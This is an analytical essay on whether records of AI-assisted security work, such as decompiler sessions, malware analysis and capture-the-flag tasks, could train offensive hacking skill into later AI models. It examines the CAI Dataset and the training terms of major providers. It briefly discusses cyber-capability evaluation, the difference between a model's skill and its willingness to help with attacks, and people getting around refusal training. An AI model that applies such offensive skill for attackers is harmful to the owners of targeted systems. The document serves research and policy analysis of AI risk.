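# Whether usage data from security tools trains offensive skill into AI models

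## The claim and the steps it depends on

Security work includes finding weaknesses in software, working out what malicious programs do, and testing whether an attacker could break into a system. Many people now use AI models for this work. They describe a task in plain language, and the model runs the analysis tools, reads the results and proposes what to try next. The products they use keep detailed records of this work, and the companies that develop the models train on some of what their users send and receive. Records of how skilled people analyze software could therefore teach later models to attack it. Whether they do, and how much they add to what models learn from other sources, depends on several steps.

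*Malware analysis with Claude Code and idalib*, a tutorial from Hex-Rays, gives a small example. Hex-Rays makes IDA Pro, a program for reverse engineering (working out what compiled software does without its source code). In the tutorial, the user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to install IDA Pro, download a malware sample and analyse it. Claude Code writes a Python script, runs it, and lists 8 functions, 20 imported functions and 16 readable text strings. Hex-Rays interprets the sample as a backdoor because it has networking functions, a fixed address for the attacker's server, and a marker that prevents it from infecting the same machine twice.

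Suppose the analyst now types a correction explaining that addresses beginning with 127 point back to the same computer, so this sample cannot reach an outside server as it stands. The record then contains a task, a method, a result and an expert's correction of how to read the result. If Anthropic trained a later model on this record, that model might become slightly better at reading unfamiliar programs. It might also gain nothing, since the sample comes from a well-known series of training exercises and written solutions are easy to find online.

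Security workers have raised related worries. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley asked on the oss-security mailing list whether AI services might absorb details of unpublished flaws from one user's session and make them easier for others to find. Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that flaws reported to such lists stay secret for 14 days at most, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Bug hunters asked HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reported flaws, whether it had trained its AI agents on their submissions. Its chief executive said it had not, according to SC Media. *Aquarium security and other organisational priors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is closer to a claim about skill. It argues that a model trained on private conversations from many companies could better understand how organisations work, and so guess better where an unfamiliar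 one is weak.

Dahlman's reply works for a particular flaw because the secret expires. But the skill of tracing an attacker's input through a compiled program to a memory error remains useful, and a model trained a year later could still learn it. The claim is about this kind of lasting skill, not leaks of passwords or client documents, which would breach confidence even if no model became better at hacking.

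### Terms

Interaction data is what passes between a user and a model in a product: prompts, outputs, files shown, tool results, edits and feedback. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, uses the term in much the same way for its Copilot assistant. Its list includes file names, the repository's structure, suggestions the user accepted or changed, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

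A session trace is the ordered record of one working session, including the model's actions, the tools' replies and the user's corrections. Other writers call it a log, a transcript or a trajectory. Agent software, as the term is used here, is the program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and it usually produces the trace. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent from public repositories. The sessions contain about 75.6 million log entries, or roughly 119 per session, covering prompts, intermediate reasoning and tool calls.

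A data flywheel is a loop in which use of a product yields data that improves the model, and the better model draws more use. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a newsletter essay, argues that coding agents suit this loop unusually well. A programmer who keeps working runs tests, tries the software and reports what broke, whereas a person who leaves a chatbot gives little sign of whether the answer helped.

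Offensive capability is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Evaluators measure it by the tasks a model completes, often capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. Most of this skill is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that the two kinds of work often draw on the same knowledge and techniques. An analyst who dissects malware to protect a hospital takes many of the same steps as someone looking for a way into the hospital's software, so a developer cannot simply remove the offensive sessions from the usage data.

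### Two ways to train on a session

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples of the behaviour a developer wants. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) explains that fine-tuning on instructions is the same kind of training, but on pairs of instructions and responses. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the model to raise the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which raises the probability that the model would write that response. With a session trace, the response is the next action and the prompt is everything before it. The model learns to do what the trace shows, including any mistakes, so a developer has to choose traces carefully.

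Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded actions more likely and its penalised actions less likely. The model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model to maximise its expected score. People can supply the scores indirectly by judging sample outputs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements and then scores further attempts. An automatic check can also supply the scores, for example by testing whether the model found the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task. If the model never makes a decent attempt, there is nothing to reward, so supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats basic instruction-following as a precondition for most of the later methods. Users' sessions could enter reinforcement learning through ratings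 and corrections, or as a source of realistic tasks for the model to attempt.

### Six conditions

The claim that security sessions train offensive skill into later models holds only if all of these conditions do.

1. The session holds skill worth learning. If the model did all the work with tools that it already handled well, the trace mostly records what it could do before. Something new has to come from outside the model. Lenny Zeltser, in *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, describes a set-up with several such sources. The analyst frames the questions and checks the findings, the analysis tools return facts about the sample, and an MCP connector (a link built on the Model Context Protocol, through which a model uses outside programs) supplies practitioners' advice on which tool suits which file.

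2. A model developer receives it. In Zeltser's set-up the malware sample stays on the analyst's machine, while prompts and tool output travel to the AI provider. An analyst who runs a model on local hardware sends nothing to a provider at all.

3. The terms allow training. GitHub's policy covers individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out, and it exempts business and enterprise customers. Some customers also have zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

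4. The session survives filtering. A developer may remove passwords and personal details, drop conversations that look like attacks, or throw out low-quality work. A trace can also get through with its most instructive part missing.

5. Training turns the session into a usable signal. Somebody, or some program, has to tell the good steps from the bad ones. Security work makes this awkward, because an analyst who finds no flaw often cannot tell whether the program was sound or the search was poor.

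6. The resulting skill exceeds what the model would have had anyway. Patrick Fussell argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that every public blog post, code repository and conference recording about a new technique can become training data. General practice in programming and reasoning may teach much of the rest. Developers can also make session traces without any users: *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, names synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning as the two main ways to produce them.

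The claim fails if any one of its conditions fails. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of them all holding would be about 26 per cent. But most of the conditions are also matters of degree. A filter that catches nine traces in ten still lets one through, and the terms of service cannot settle whether that is enough to teach a model anything, because the answer depends on how training works.

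The last condition is the easiest to overlook because models improve quickly for other reasons. OpenAI reported that its scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Users' sessions could have contributed a lot to an increase like that, or nothing. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference in skill between a model trained with certain data and the same model trained without it.

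### What "quietly" can mean

People who suspect their work is training a model often say this happens "quietly," which can refer to at least three different complaints.

One step is that training happens by default and few users notice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that consumers rarely read privacy policies, let alone understand them correctly. Dahlman calls the automatic enrolment of non-enterprise users a "common dark pattern", a term for design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. GitHub announced its policy on its public blog and told readers where to opt out, but a Copilot user who never saw the post and never opened the settings page is still enrolled.

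Another complaint is that developers do not disclose the details of their training. A company can state that it may train on conversations without saying which ones it used, how many, at what stage or after what filtering. King and colleagues judge that developers' policies often lack essential information about their practices. Even a user who has read the whole policy may therefore not know what the company did within the limits of that policy.

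The word can also mean that the developer never intended the effect. A laboratory might train a model on ordinary debugging sessions to build a better coding assistant. Those sessions teach it to find the cause of a crash, which is also one of the steps an attacker takes to turn a crash into a break-in. The model's offensive skill could then rise as a side effect that perhaps nobody at the laboratory measured.

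These complaints need different evidence. Product settings and user studies can help show whether users notice how their data is used. Only developers' statements or an inspection of their records can show what went into a training run. Experiments can test whether training unintentionally improved a model's offensive skill, which could happen even at a company that had fully told its users how it uses their data.

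### Skill and willingness

A model may become more useful to an attacker because it can do more or because it refuses less. A customer would experience either change as a more helpful model. OpenAI made both changes at once in GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model "lowers the refusal boundary" for legitimate security work and adds new capabilities, including reverse engineering of compiled programs.

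Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a mathematical model for measuring both within one framework, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists assessing both as a research priority. Confusing the two can make a change in propensity look like a large gain in capability. For example, a model that could solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half the tasks, regardless of difficulty, would score 30 per cent. If further training only removed the refusals, its score would double without any gain in capability.

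Session traces from security work could well make a model more willing to help with attacks, since they show an assistant going along with requests that look like attacks. A test of whether the traces add skill therefore has to count refusals separately, or compare models in a condition where neither refuses. The distinction between willingness and skill also matters for remedies. A developer can respond to greater willingness by training the model to refuse clear abuse, as OpenAI says it does, but refusal training is not meant to remove the skill, so anyone who gets around the refusals can still use it.

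### What depends on the answer

An analyst has good reasons to opt out whether or not usage data trains offensive skill into models, above all client confidentiality. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* adds that a user may want to delete data to avoid contributing to "a particularly concerning AI capability". That reason matters only if the sessions give the developer something it would not get elsewhere. Even then, one person's traces are a tiny share of the total, so the effect would depend on how many skilled people withhold theirs.

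Developers have to choose whether to filter security sessions out of the training data. Doing so would be a sensible precaution if those sessions were a major source of offensive skill. If most of that skill comes with general programming ability, filtering would add little safety and could make the model less useful to defenders.

The claim affects when models need risk assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because reliable testing has become harder. A developer that updates a model with new interaction data may consider the change minor. If such data can appreciably raise offensive skill, the updated model needs its own round of cyber testing, even when the underlying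 model has already passed one.

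## What a security session records and who receives it

Reverse engineers read much of their code in a decompiler, a program that turns a compiled file back into text resembling the C programming language. Two of the most widely used are IDA Pro and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free in 2019. Their makers designed them for a person at a screen, but an MCP connector lets a model use them too. It presents the decompiler's functions as a list of named tools that the model can call with short structured messages.

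### From the decompiler to the model

*GhidraMCP*, an open-source connector, gives a model 70 tools for tasks such as decompiling functions, renaming symbols and annotating code. A call passes through four programs. The AI client, such as Claude Desktop, sends the model's request to a small bridge program, which forwards it to a plugin running inside Ghidra. The plugin gets the result from Ghidra and returns it by the same path. *PyGhidra-MCP*, a command-line alternative, lets an agent work through files without a Ghidra window open.

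Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* describes an official connector for IDA Pro that can attach to the database an analyst already has open or start IDA in the background. It also describes the method used in the previous section's malware tutorial, where the agent wrote its own script and needed no connector. With a connector, the trace contains a series of small questions and answers, while with a script it contains analysis code that someone could reuse.

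Connectors can also pick up things that the analyst never typed. *IDA Pro MCP*, a community connector, has functions that return the address and function the user has currently selected, so a trace can show where an experienced person chose to look. Decompiled text also includes the names and comments that people have added. If an analyst has spent a week naming a program's functions, the model receives some of that work whenever it retrieves the code. In other projects the model supplies the names, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in *Examining the Capabilities of GhidraMCP and Claude LLM for Reverse Engineering Malware*, a university study. Those annotations add little that the model could not already produce.

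The file itself can stay on the analyst's computer, as in Zeltser's set-up. But each tool result goes into the model's context (the text it processes to generate its next step), so the provider of a hosted model receives the decompiled functions one at a time.

### One session, step by step

In an invented example of what a trace contains, a beginner's capture-the-flag task supplies a small program that asks for a password and answers "correct" or "wrong". The password is the hidden string the user must find to solve the task. The user opens the file in Ghidra, connects a model and types, "Find the password. Start from the code that prints 'wrong'."

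The model calls the connector's search tool and then its decompile tool. Ghidra returns about forty lines of code, including a loop that alters each typed character and compares the result with a stored table. The model writes a hypothesis that the program combines every character with the same fixed number, so reversing that operation on the table should reveal the password. It writes and runs a short script to do this. The script prints four readable letters followed by nonsense. The model writes that it may have copied the table from the wrong place, copies it again and gets the same result.

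The user now types, "The table is fine. The number changes after every fourth character." The model finds the line it had overlooked, changes the script and gets a readable string. It runs the program with that string, and the program prints "correct".

The trace might hold a few thousand words by this point, and the roughly twenty that the user wrote contain most of the human expertise. The opening instruction reflects a habit of experienced reverse engineers, who often work backwards from a message the program prints. The correction rules out a wrong explanation and supplies the right one. The code Ghidra returned is specific to this file, and a model would learn little from it alone. The hypothesis and the scripts mostly show what the model could already do. The final "correct" lets a developer identify the session as a success without asking a person to read it, and then compare the model's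 failed attempt with the one that followed the correction.

In many sessions, people contribute less than in this one. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an agent that competed in a 48-hour contest on industrial systems. The contest drew more than 1,000 teams and included binary analysis and reverse engineering. People started the agent, gave it minor guidance, and afterwards studied the challenges it had not solved, so a log of its entry would mostly record a model's work.

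Agent software also resends the conversation so far with each request, because a hosted model generally keeps no memory between requests. If each of n requests adds one new message and repeats the earlier ones, the log contains n(n + 1)/2 messages. For 20 requests, that is 210 messages, only 20 of them different. *Alias1 Model*, a product page from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, reports an average of 15,430 input tokens and 436 output tokens per request. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with one of that company's models on 33 capture-the-flag tasks and counted 1.01 billion input tokens and 14.6 million output tokens.

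Long instructions and tool results account for some of that imbalance. But because later requests repeat earlier messages, anyone who obtains one late request has nearly the whole session, unless the software has shortened the history. The repetition also means that a count of messages in the raw logs may include the early ones many times.

### Who holds a copy

Several parties can receive some or all of a session's data. In the table below, "telemetry" means usage data that a program sends back to its maker.

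| Party | What it can receive |
|---|---|
| The user's own machine | The full log and the decompiler's database |
| Agent-software vendor | Whatever its telemetry includes, from error counts to entire sessions |
| Routing service | Every request and reply it passes between the software and the model |
| Model provider | Every request, including the repeated history, and every reply |
| Logging or tracing service | Steps, timings and often the full text, if the user sends them off the machine |
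| Customers and research partners | Copies that another party passes on |

Mayoral-Vilches (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* that the model provider is only the most visible recipient. The README for CAI, open-source agent software from Alias Robotics, is titled *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* and shows how easily the number of parties grows. A user can reach models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, and can turn on a tool called Phoenix to trace each step. A connector to Burp Suite, which intercepts web traffic, can give the model the history of that traffic. CAI also logs each run and lets the user load old logs into a new session as reference. If the new session uses a different provider, that provider also receives the old material.

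When the model runs locally, no outside model provider receives the session, but the agent software may still send it to the software's maker. The CAI Dataset includes calls to models running through Ollama, a program for using models on one's own hardware. Alias Robotics received those sessions because CAI sent them.

A company can also stop data from reaching other recipients while keeping a record itself. CSI, a newer Alias Robotics program, runs other firms' agent software, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and routes all their requests through a proxy on the user's machine. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the proxy suppresses those programs' own telemetry and writes every request to a single ledger. The newer logs in the CAI Dataset come from CSI, so a user who chose CSI because it filters telemetry could still be supplying sessions to Alias Robotics.

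### The CAI Dataset

Mayoral-Vilches, who works at Alias Robotics, believes the CAI Dataset is the largest described collection of security work done with language models. It covers 428 days, from 22 March 2025 to 25 May 2026, and contains 230,935 session logs and 26,027,742 user prompts. The data came from 16,768 internet addresses in 123 countries and takes up 18.07 terabytes. Mayoral-Vilches writes that the company designed CAI as "a data collector first and a user-facing CLI second" (a CLI is a program that people operate by typing commands). A typical log records requests, replies, tool calls and tool outputs in order, including the steps that failed.

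Telemetry is on by default, and the paper and the README differ on how fully users can opt out. Mayoral-Vilches writes that users can disable collection entirely, whereas *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* describes a setting that turns off "some of the data collection features".

The company cites Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as its legal basis. That article allows data processing for a "legitimate interest" without consent, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. The company also cites the law's safeguards for research. Mayoral-Vilches adds that researchers get CAI free and contribute data instead of paying, and that CAI came out of an EU-funded programme. The European Innovation Council lists an EU contribution of about €2.5 million to the company's project.

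The README's notice lists the purposes of collection as improving detection accuracy, publishing research and deciding on new features. The list does not include training models or supplying sessions to customers. Yet the paper treats supervised fine-tuning as the most demanding intended use of the corpus, and the company offers portions of it to partner organisations and selected customers, though the public cannot obtain it. The owners of the systems that users tested had even less say than the users, since the notice addresses only people who install CAI.

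The corpus may also include paying users' sessions. It contains about 5.3 million calls to alias1, a model that Alias Robotics advertises as exclusive to subscribers, but the published counts do not separate subscribers' calls from the company's own. The company promises subscribers that it will not share their data with third parties.

Mayoral-Vilches sorted the prompts with simple automatic rules, which classed 36.4 per cent as offensive, 20.1 per cent as showing explicit attacker intent, 27.5 per cent as business or integration work, and 4.4 per cent as defensive. The prompts refer to 23,147 internet domains, including those of banks, telephone companies and government bodies. Web and network testing dominate, but "reversing" appears 1.7 million times and "Android" 361,000 times, so the corpus probably includes a fair amount of reverse engineering.

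A scan found credentials in the prompts of 1,059 sessions, or 0.46 per cent. Typically, a user pastes in a settings file full of access keys and tells the agent to continue. A separate count found that 0.76 per cent of sessions reveal production systems through internal hostnames, storage names and similar identifiers. The company removes the fields that link a session to a user before delivery, but it leaves recipients to remove the secrets. Removing a password would still leave the technique in the data.

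Mayoral-Vilches also proposes retraining a model on the growing corpus every week. Collection adds roughly 540 sessions and 60,000 prompts a day, or about 1.6 per cent to the total each week. He considers anything above 1 per cent enough to shift the data measurably but reports no experiment to support that threshold. If collection continued at the same rate, weekly additions would fall below 1 per cent after about day 700, only nine months beyond the period he studied.

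He warns more broadly that a few model providers are accumulating a large share of the world's knowledge of live targets, attack methods and access keys, and that a breach or political misuse could do damage on a national scale. He recommends specialised models that organisations run on their own premises. Alias Robotics sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation, and the CAI Dataset gathers the same sort of material at one more company. That interest does not remove the danger he describes, and the leaked keys are direct evidence that users hand over sensitive material.

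### Testing the numbers

The paper's count of 26 million prompts looks too high. Its figures for calls to each model imply about 35.3 million calls, or 1.4 per prompt, but Mayoral-Vilches notes that one prompt typically triggers several calls, as the agent uses tools and reads the results. In the password example, two prompts led to about seven calls. At an average of five calls per prompt, 35.3 million calls would correspond to about 7 million prompts.

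The leaked keys support the same conclusion. One GitHub access token appears 1,023 times in three sessions, and one Anthropic key appears 109 times in a single session. A person is unlikely to have pasted them that often. Software that resends the conversation history and logs it again would produce this pattern, as would a script that reuses the same prompt.

Even 7 million would be a large number, but most prompts are short. The median length is 75 characters, about the length of the opening instruction in the password example. The longest is 180,626,398 characters, or roughly 45 million tokens, and Mayoral-Vilches describes it as a bulk paste. No model in the industrial contest could have read it whole; alias1, for example, could take in 200,000 tokens at once.

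The storage figure is also a poor guide to how much human expertise the data contains. At the paper's average of 625 characters per prompt, 26 million prompts would take up about 16 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the 18 terabytes. Replies, tool output and repeated history probably make up most of the rest.

The session count is easier to believe. The *cai-framework* page on pepy.tech records 92,831 downloads of CAI, or about 2.5 logged sessions per download. This is only a rough check, because some downloads are automated and one person can install the program several times. About 68,000 of the logs, or 30 per cent, have no identifiable username, and Mayoral-Vilches attributes these mostly to internal lab machines, automated test systems and fresh virtual machines. The corpus also contains hundreds of thousands of calls to experimental models with names such as "qwen3-8b-pentestr1",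 which look more like research runs than outside users' work. One version of the log format recorded only session boundaries and totals, with the conversation stored elsewhere.

The geographical figures are inconsistent. Mayoral-Vilches reports that 12,730 of the 16,768 addresses fall on a single point in Vitoria-Gasteiz, the company's home city, because the location service uses it as a default for Spain. Excluding them would leave about 4,000, but the breakdown by continent, which he describes as excluding that point, covers 14,329.

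His classes overlap, which weakens the paper's statement that offensive and attacker-intent prompts together make up a majority. The two shares add up to 56.5 per cent, but they cover more than half of all prompts only if less than about a third of the attacker-intent prompts also count as offensive. The paper says the categories overlap by design but doesn't give the size of the overlap. The rules also classify each prompt separately, and a single prompt rarely shows whether the user had permission. "Scan this server" could come from a criminal or from a tester the server's owner hired. The 4.4 per cent figure for defence may therefore leave out much defensive work that uses offensive methods.

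A simpler weakness is that keyword counts can include unrelated text. The paper reports 6.95 million mentions of "nc", a command for opening network connections, but fewer than 100,000 of "netcat", the same tool's full name. People usually type the short form, and capture-the-flag instructions often include it. But the letters also occur inside "function", "since" and "encoded", so a search that ignores word boundaries would match ordinary English and code. The 406,000 mentions of "robot" may include references to robots.txt, a file that web testers routinely check.

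It is also hard to tell practice from real attacks. Mayoral-Vilches observes that training and competition sites account for only about 0.7 per cent of the web addresses in the prompts, and infers that the corpus is far from pure capture-the-flag work. But "flag" appears 20.8 million times, and 24 per cent of the addresses belong to private networks, where capture-the-flag targets often run. CAI also has a setting for the address of such a target. The domains of banks and telephone companies suggest that some of the testing was real, but the proportion can't be derived from these counts.

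The same caution applies to the paper's most alarming case, a session that moves in about an hour and a half from surveying a target to stealing data and keeping hidden access. Mayoral-Vilches reconstructed the session from the user's prompts and presents it as evidence that AI increases what criminals can do. The prompts do not show that any step worked, and they switch between so many unrelated technologies that they could come from a scripted test of what the model would agree to do.

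The credential rate could be too low or too high. The scan detects recognisable formats such as access keys, so it would miss an ordinary password typed in a sentence. It also counts web login tokens, which turned up in 572 sessions and can come from practice targets as well as real ones.

### Whether Alias Robotics trained its models on the corpus

Alias Robotics had the sessions and a reason to use them, since it develops its own family of security models, called alias. In *The AI Paradox in Cybersecurity*, it promotes "CAI's specialized datasets" as an advantage over general models. Its *Cybersecurity-specialized LLMs* presents the models as trained for the tasks of real operators but does not name a corpus. The alias1 page comes closest to listing the training data, which it describes as curated cybersecurity datasets, capture-the-flag challenges and exploit databases. The curated datasets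 could include user sessions, but the page does not mention sessions.

The dataset paper proposes several recipes for training a model on the corpus but reports no model trained on it. In the simplest, a developer would keep the offensive, defensive and attacker-intent prompts, remove near-duplicates and anything that overlaps with the test questions, and fine-tune a fairly small model on 100,000 to 500,000 records. Another would train a smaller "student" model, such as alias2-mini, on successful sessions and labelled failures. A longer recipe would add reinforcement learning with automatically checked results.

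Mayoral-Vilches bases the case for this on PentestGPT, an earlier system that guided people through penetration tests. He concludes from it that the main bottleneck is a lack of expert session traces, not the models' basic ability. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT's findings differently, reporting that models handled individual steps well but lost track of longer plans because they could hold only limited text, favoured their most recent actions, and made things up. Training on expert sessions might help with these problems, but so might a larger context or better agent software.

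The alias models have improved. On 33 tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Alias Robotics reports that alias0 solved 6 in May 2025, alias1 solved 14 that October, alias2 solved 25 in January 2026, and alias3 solved 28 in April. Each model had three attempts per task. The corpus grew over the same months, so user sessions may have helped. But the models also changed in other ways. The CAI README describes alias0 as a "Model-of-Models", while the company describes alias1 as a single model with more than 500 billion parameters. None of these results compares a model trained on the corpus with the same model trained without it.

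The results are less impressive on an easier set of 23 challenges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), where alias1 and alias0 both succeeded 67 per cent of the time, behind the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 75 per cent. However, the set was nearly too easy to show large gains, and alias1 was much faster on at least one reverse-engineering task, taking under 4 minutes compared with 37 for alias0.

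Agent software can change the score as much as a new model can. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested alias2-mini on the same 33 Cybench tasks, running it in different agent software. It solved 7 with CAI and 15 with either Claude Code or Codex. That eight-task difference equals the reported gain from alias0 to alias1. When four agent programs worked in parallel and shared their findings, the total rose to 19.

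## Which sessions providers and security platforms may train on

Whether a company may train on a security session depends mostly on the account the analyst uses. Alias Robotics collects sessions from anyone who leaves CAI's telemetry on. The larger providers have separate rules for personal subscriptions and business customers, with exceptions for connectors, feedback and conversations that look dangerous. Several of those exceptions affect security work more than ordinary programming. The rules cover only what a company permits itself to train on, and it may use much less.

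### Personal accounts

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for personal accounts and asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could use their chats and coding sessions to improve Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The choice also covers Claude Code when someone uses it through one of those plans. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to answer before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic elsewhere calls this an explicit opt-in, though opt-in schemes usually just leave out people who don't answer.

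By default, OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user turns off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate setting, "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI can train on extra context from the environments where Codex works. For a reverse engineer, that context might include scripts, notes and unpacked files. Turning off the ChatGPT setting doesn't change the Codex one, so an analyst who wants to withhold everything has to check both.

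GitHub made training on usage data the default for Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ on 24 April 2026. People who had already refused to share data for product improvement stayed opted out (GitHub, *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). GitHub may collect the code around the user's cursor, the comments they write and how they navigate a project. It does not train on private repositories "at rest", but it may train on whatever Copilot processes while someone works in one. If an analyst keeps decompiled code in a private repository, GitHub may therefore train on any part they ask Copilot about.

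Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, lets people choose at sign-up whether it may train on their data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on users' prompts, code and editor actions if they turn Privacy Mode off. Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may also pass prompts to the developer of whichever model the user selects, except for accounts created before 15 October 2025. That developer may then hold the session under its own terms. Using one's own API key (a code that identifies a paying customer to a model provider) does not keep the session away from Cursor, because requests still go through its servers.

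Google's rules for Antigravity, a coding tool built around AI agents, have confused its users. Google uses interactions to improve its machine-learning technology, allows employees and contractors to read them, and tells users who object to go to the settings. But a user in *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a thread on Google's developer forum, found only a telemetry switch there. Someone else replied that this switch was the training opt-out. A reply to j1251 in *Data privacy for commercial use* supports that interpretation, saying that turning telemetry off stops Antigravity from collecting interactions used to improve the service. An analyst who took "telemetry" to mean crash reports could easily leave it on.

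Whether a provider may train on a session can depend as much on how the user logs in as on which product they use. In 2025, Google could train on sessions in Gemini CLI, its command-line assistant, if they used an unpaid API key but not if they used a paid one, according to the tool's documentation. This difference would have applied even if an analyst had run the same commands on the same file with both keys.

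The main terms for the five providers are as follows.

| Provider | Training on personal accounts | How long it keeps or may use sessions | Exempt by default | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User must choose | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Team, Enterprise, Education, Government, API | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | On until turned off | Saved chats stay in the user's history until deleted; temporary chats last up to 30 days | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare, API | November 2026 |
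| Google (Antigravity) | On until turned off | Until the user requests deletion | Google Workspace, Google Cloud | Undated |
| GitHub (Copilot) | On until turned off | No period announced | Business, Enterprise, students, teachers | April 2026 |
| Cursor | User chooses at sign-up | No general period given | Accounts with Privacy Mode on | September 2026 |

The Google exemption and deletion rule come from terms quoted in *Antigravity data training opt out*, another forum thread. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports the exemption for students and teachers. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found Cursor's main promises on training unchanged on 9 September 2026.

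### Changing one's mind

An opt-out mostly protects future sessions. GitHub stops collecting data "from that point forward". OpenAI likewise promises, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, to leave new conversations out of training. Neither promise covers sessions the companies already have.

Anthropic lets users exclude a stored conversation from future training by deleting it. Its 2025 rules also apply to old sessions that someone resumes. If an analyst began an investigation before the change, later allowed training, and then reopened the session to check one detail, Anthropic could probably train on the earlier messages too, because its description of the data covers the entire related conversation.

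Opting out does not remove anything from a model that has already been trained. DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, says Anthropic cannot take back data once a training run using it has started. If an analyst opts out in April, a model trained in March keeps whatever it learned from their work. GitHub users also have the right to request deletion of their data and to object to some processing. Those rights may help remove a name or an email address, but a method for tracing a memory error is probably not personal data once nobody can link it to the person who used it.

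Users also can't easily see what they might want to delete. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found no web page where people could view the Claude Code transcripts on Anthropic's servers, and the same seemed true of Codex and Gemini. Claude Code keeps plain-text copies on the user's machine for 30 days by default. An analyst can use these to help reconstruct what they sent, but not to determine what Anthropic kept.

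### Business accounts

Business customers get stronger promises. Anthropic promises in *Data usage* not to train "generative models" on commercial users' code or prompts unless they volunteer the data, for example through its Development Partner Program. Read literally, that wording still allows Anthropic to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. In September 2026, Anthropic made a broader promise never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission, which covers classifiers too.

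An employer's subscription does not protect work done through another account. A consultant who examines a client's firmware with a personal Claude Pro plan works under the personal terms, even if the client pays for Claude Enterprise. GitHub partly addresses this problem by excluding interaction data associated with enterprise-owned repositories from training.

The exemptions for business accounts also affect whose skill a provider can learn from. Security teams at banks and large technology companies mostly use these accounts, so their sessions probably stay out of training. The remaining sessions come from independent researchers, freelancers and hobbyists, some of whom are excellent at finding flaws. The exemptions therefore reduce the number of expert sessions available for training but don't eliminate them.

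### Decompiler output and the connector exclusion

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, even when a user has allowed training, the company excludes raw content from connectors, including local and remote MCP servers, unless it is "directly copied" into the conversation. GhidraMCP runs as a local MCP server, so the decompiled code it returns should be excluded.

In the Hex-Rays malware tutorial, however, Claude Code used its own script instead of a connector. If that script had printed a decompiled function, it is unclear whether Anthropic would have excluded the function in the same way.

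The wording suggests that the exception for connectors would not cover decompiler output obtained by running a terminal command. Anthropic includes the entire conversation and any content in it in the data it may train on, then excepts connectors, and a terminal command is a different way of getting the text. Anthropic's example, Google Drive, also suggests that the company wanted to protect documents stored in other services. An analyst could reply that the decompiler's output is equally raw whichever way it reaches the model, and that the user copied nothing. That reading is possible, but the first fits the wording better. Anthropic could still apply a broader exclusion in practice.

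If the first reading is right, two analysts could examine the same function and give Anthropic different rights over it because one used a connector and the other a script, and neither would have much reason to expect the difference.

The exclusion also seems to leave out less than it first appears. In the password example from the previous section, it would remove the forty or so lines of code that came from Ghidra through the connector, but it would probably leave the user's opening instruction, the model's hypothesis, the scripts and their output, the correction about every fourth character, and the final "correct". The scripts include the table of values the model copied from the decompiled code. Anthropic might count that table as connector content. The phrase "directly copied into your conversation" more naturally describes a person pasting it in, but either way the scripts are part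 of Claude's own output.

So the exclusion mainly protects the file being examined, not the analyst's expertise. Removing the code could still make the remaining text harder to train on, because the model's explanations would refer to missing lines.

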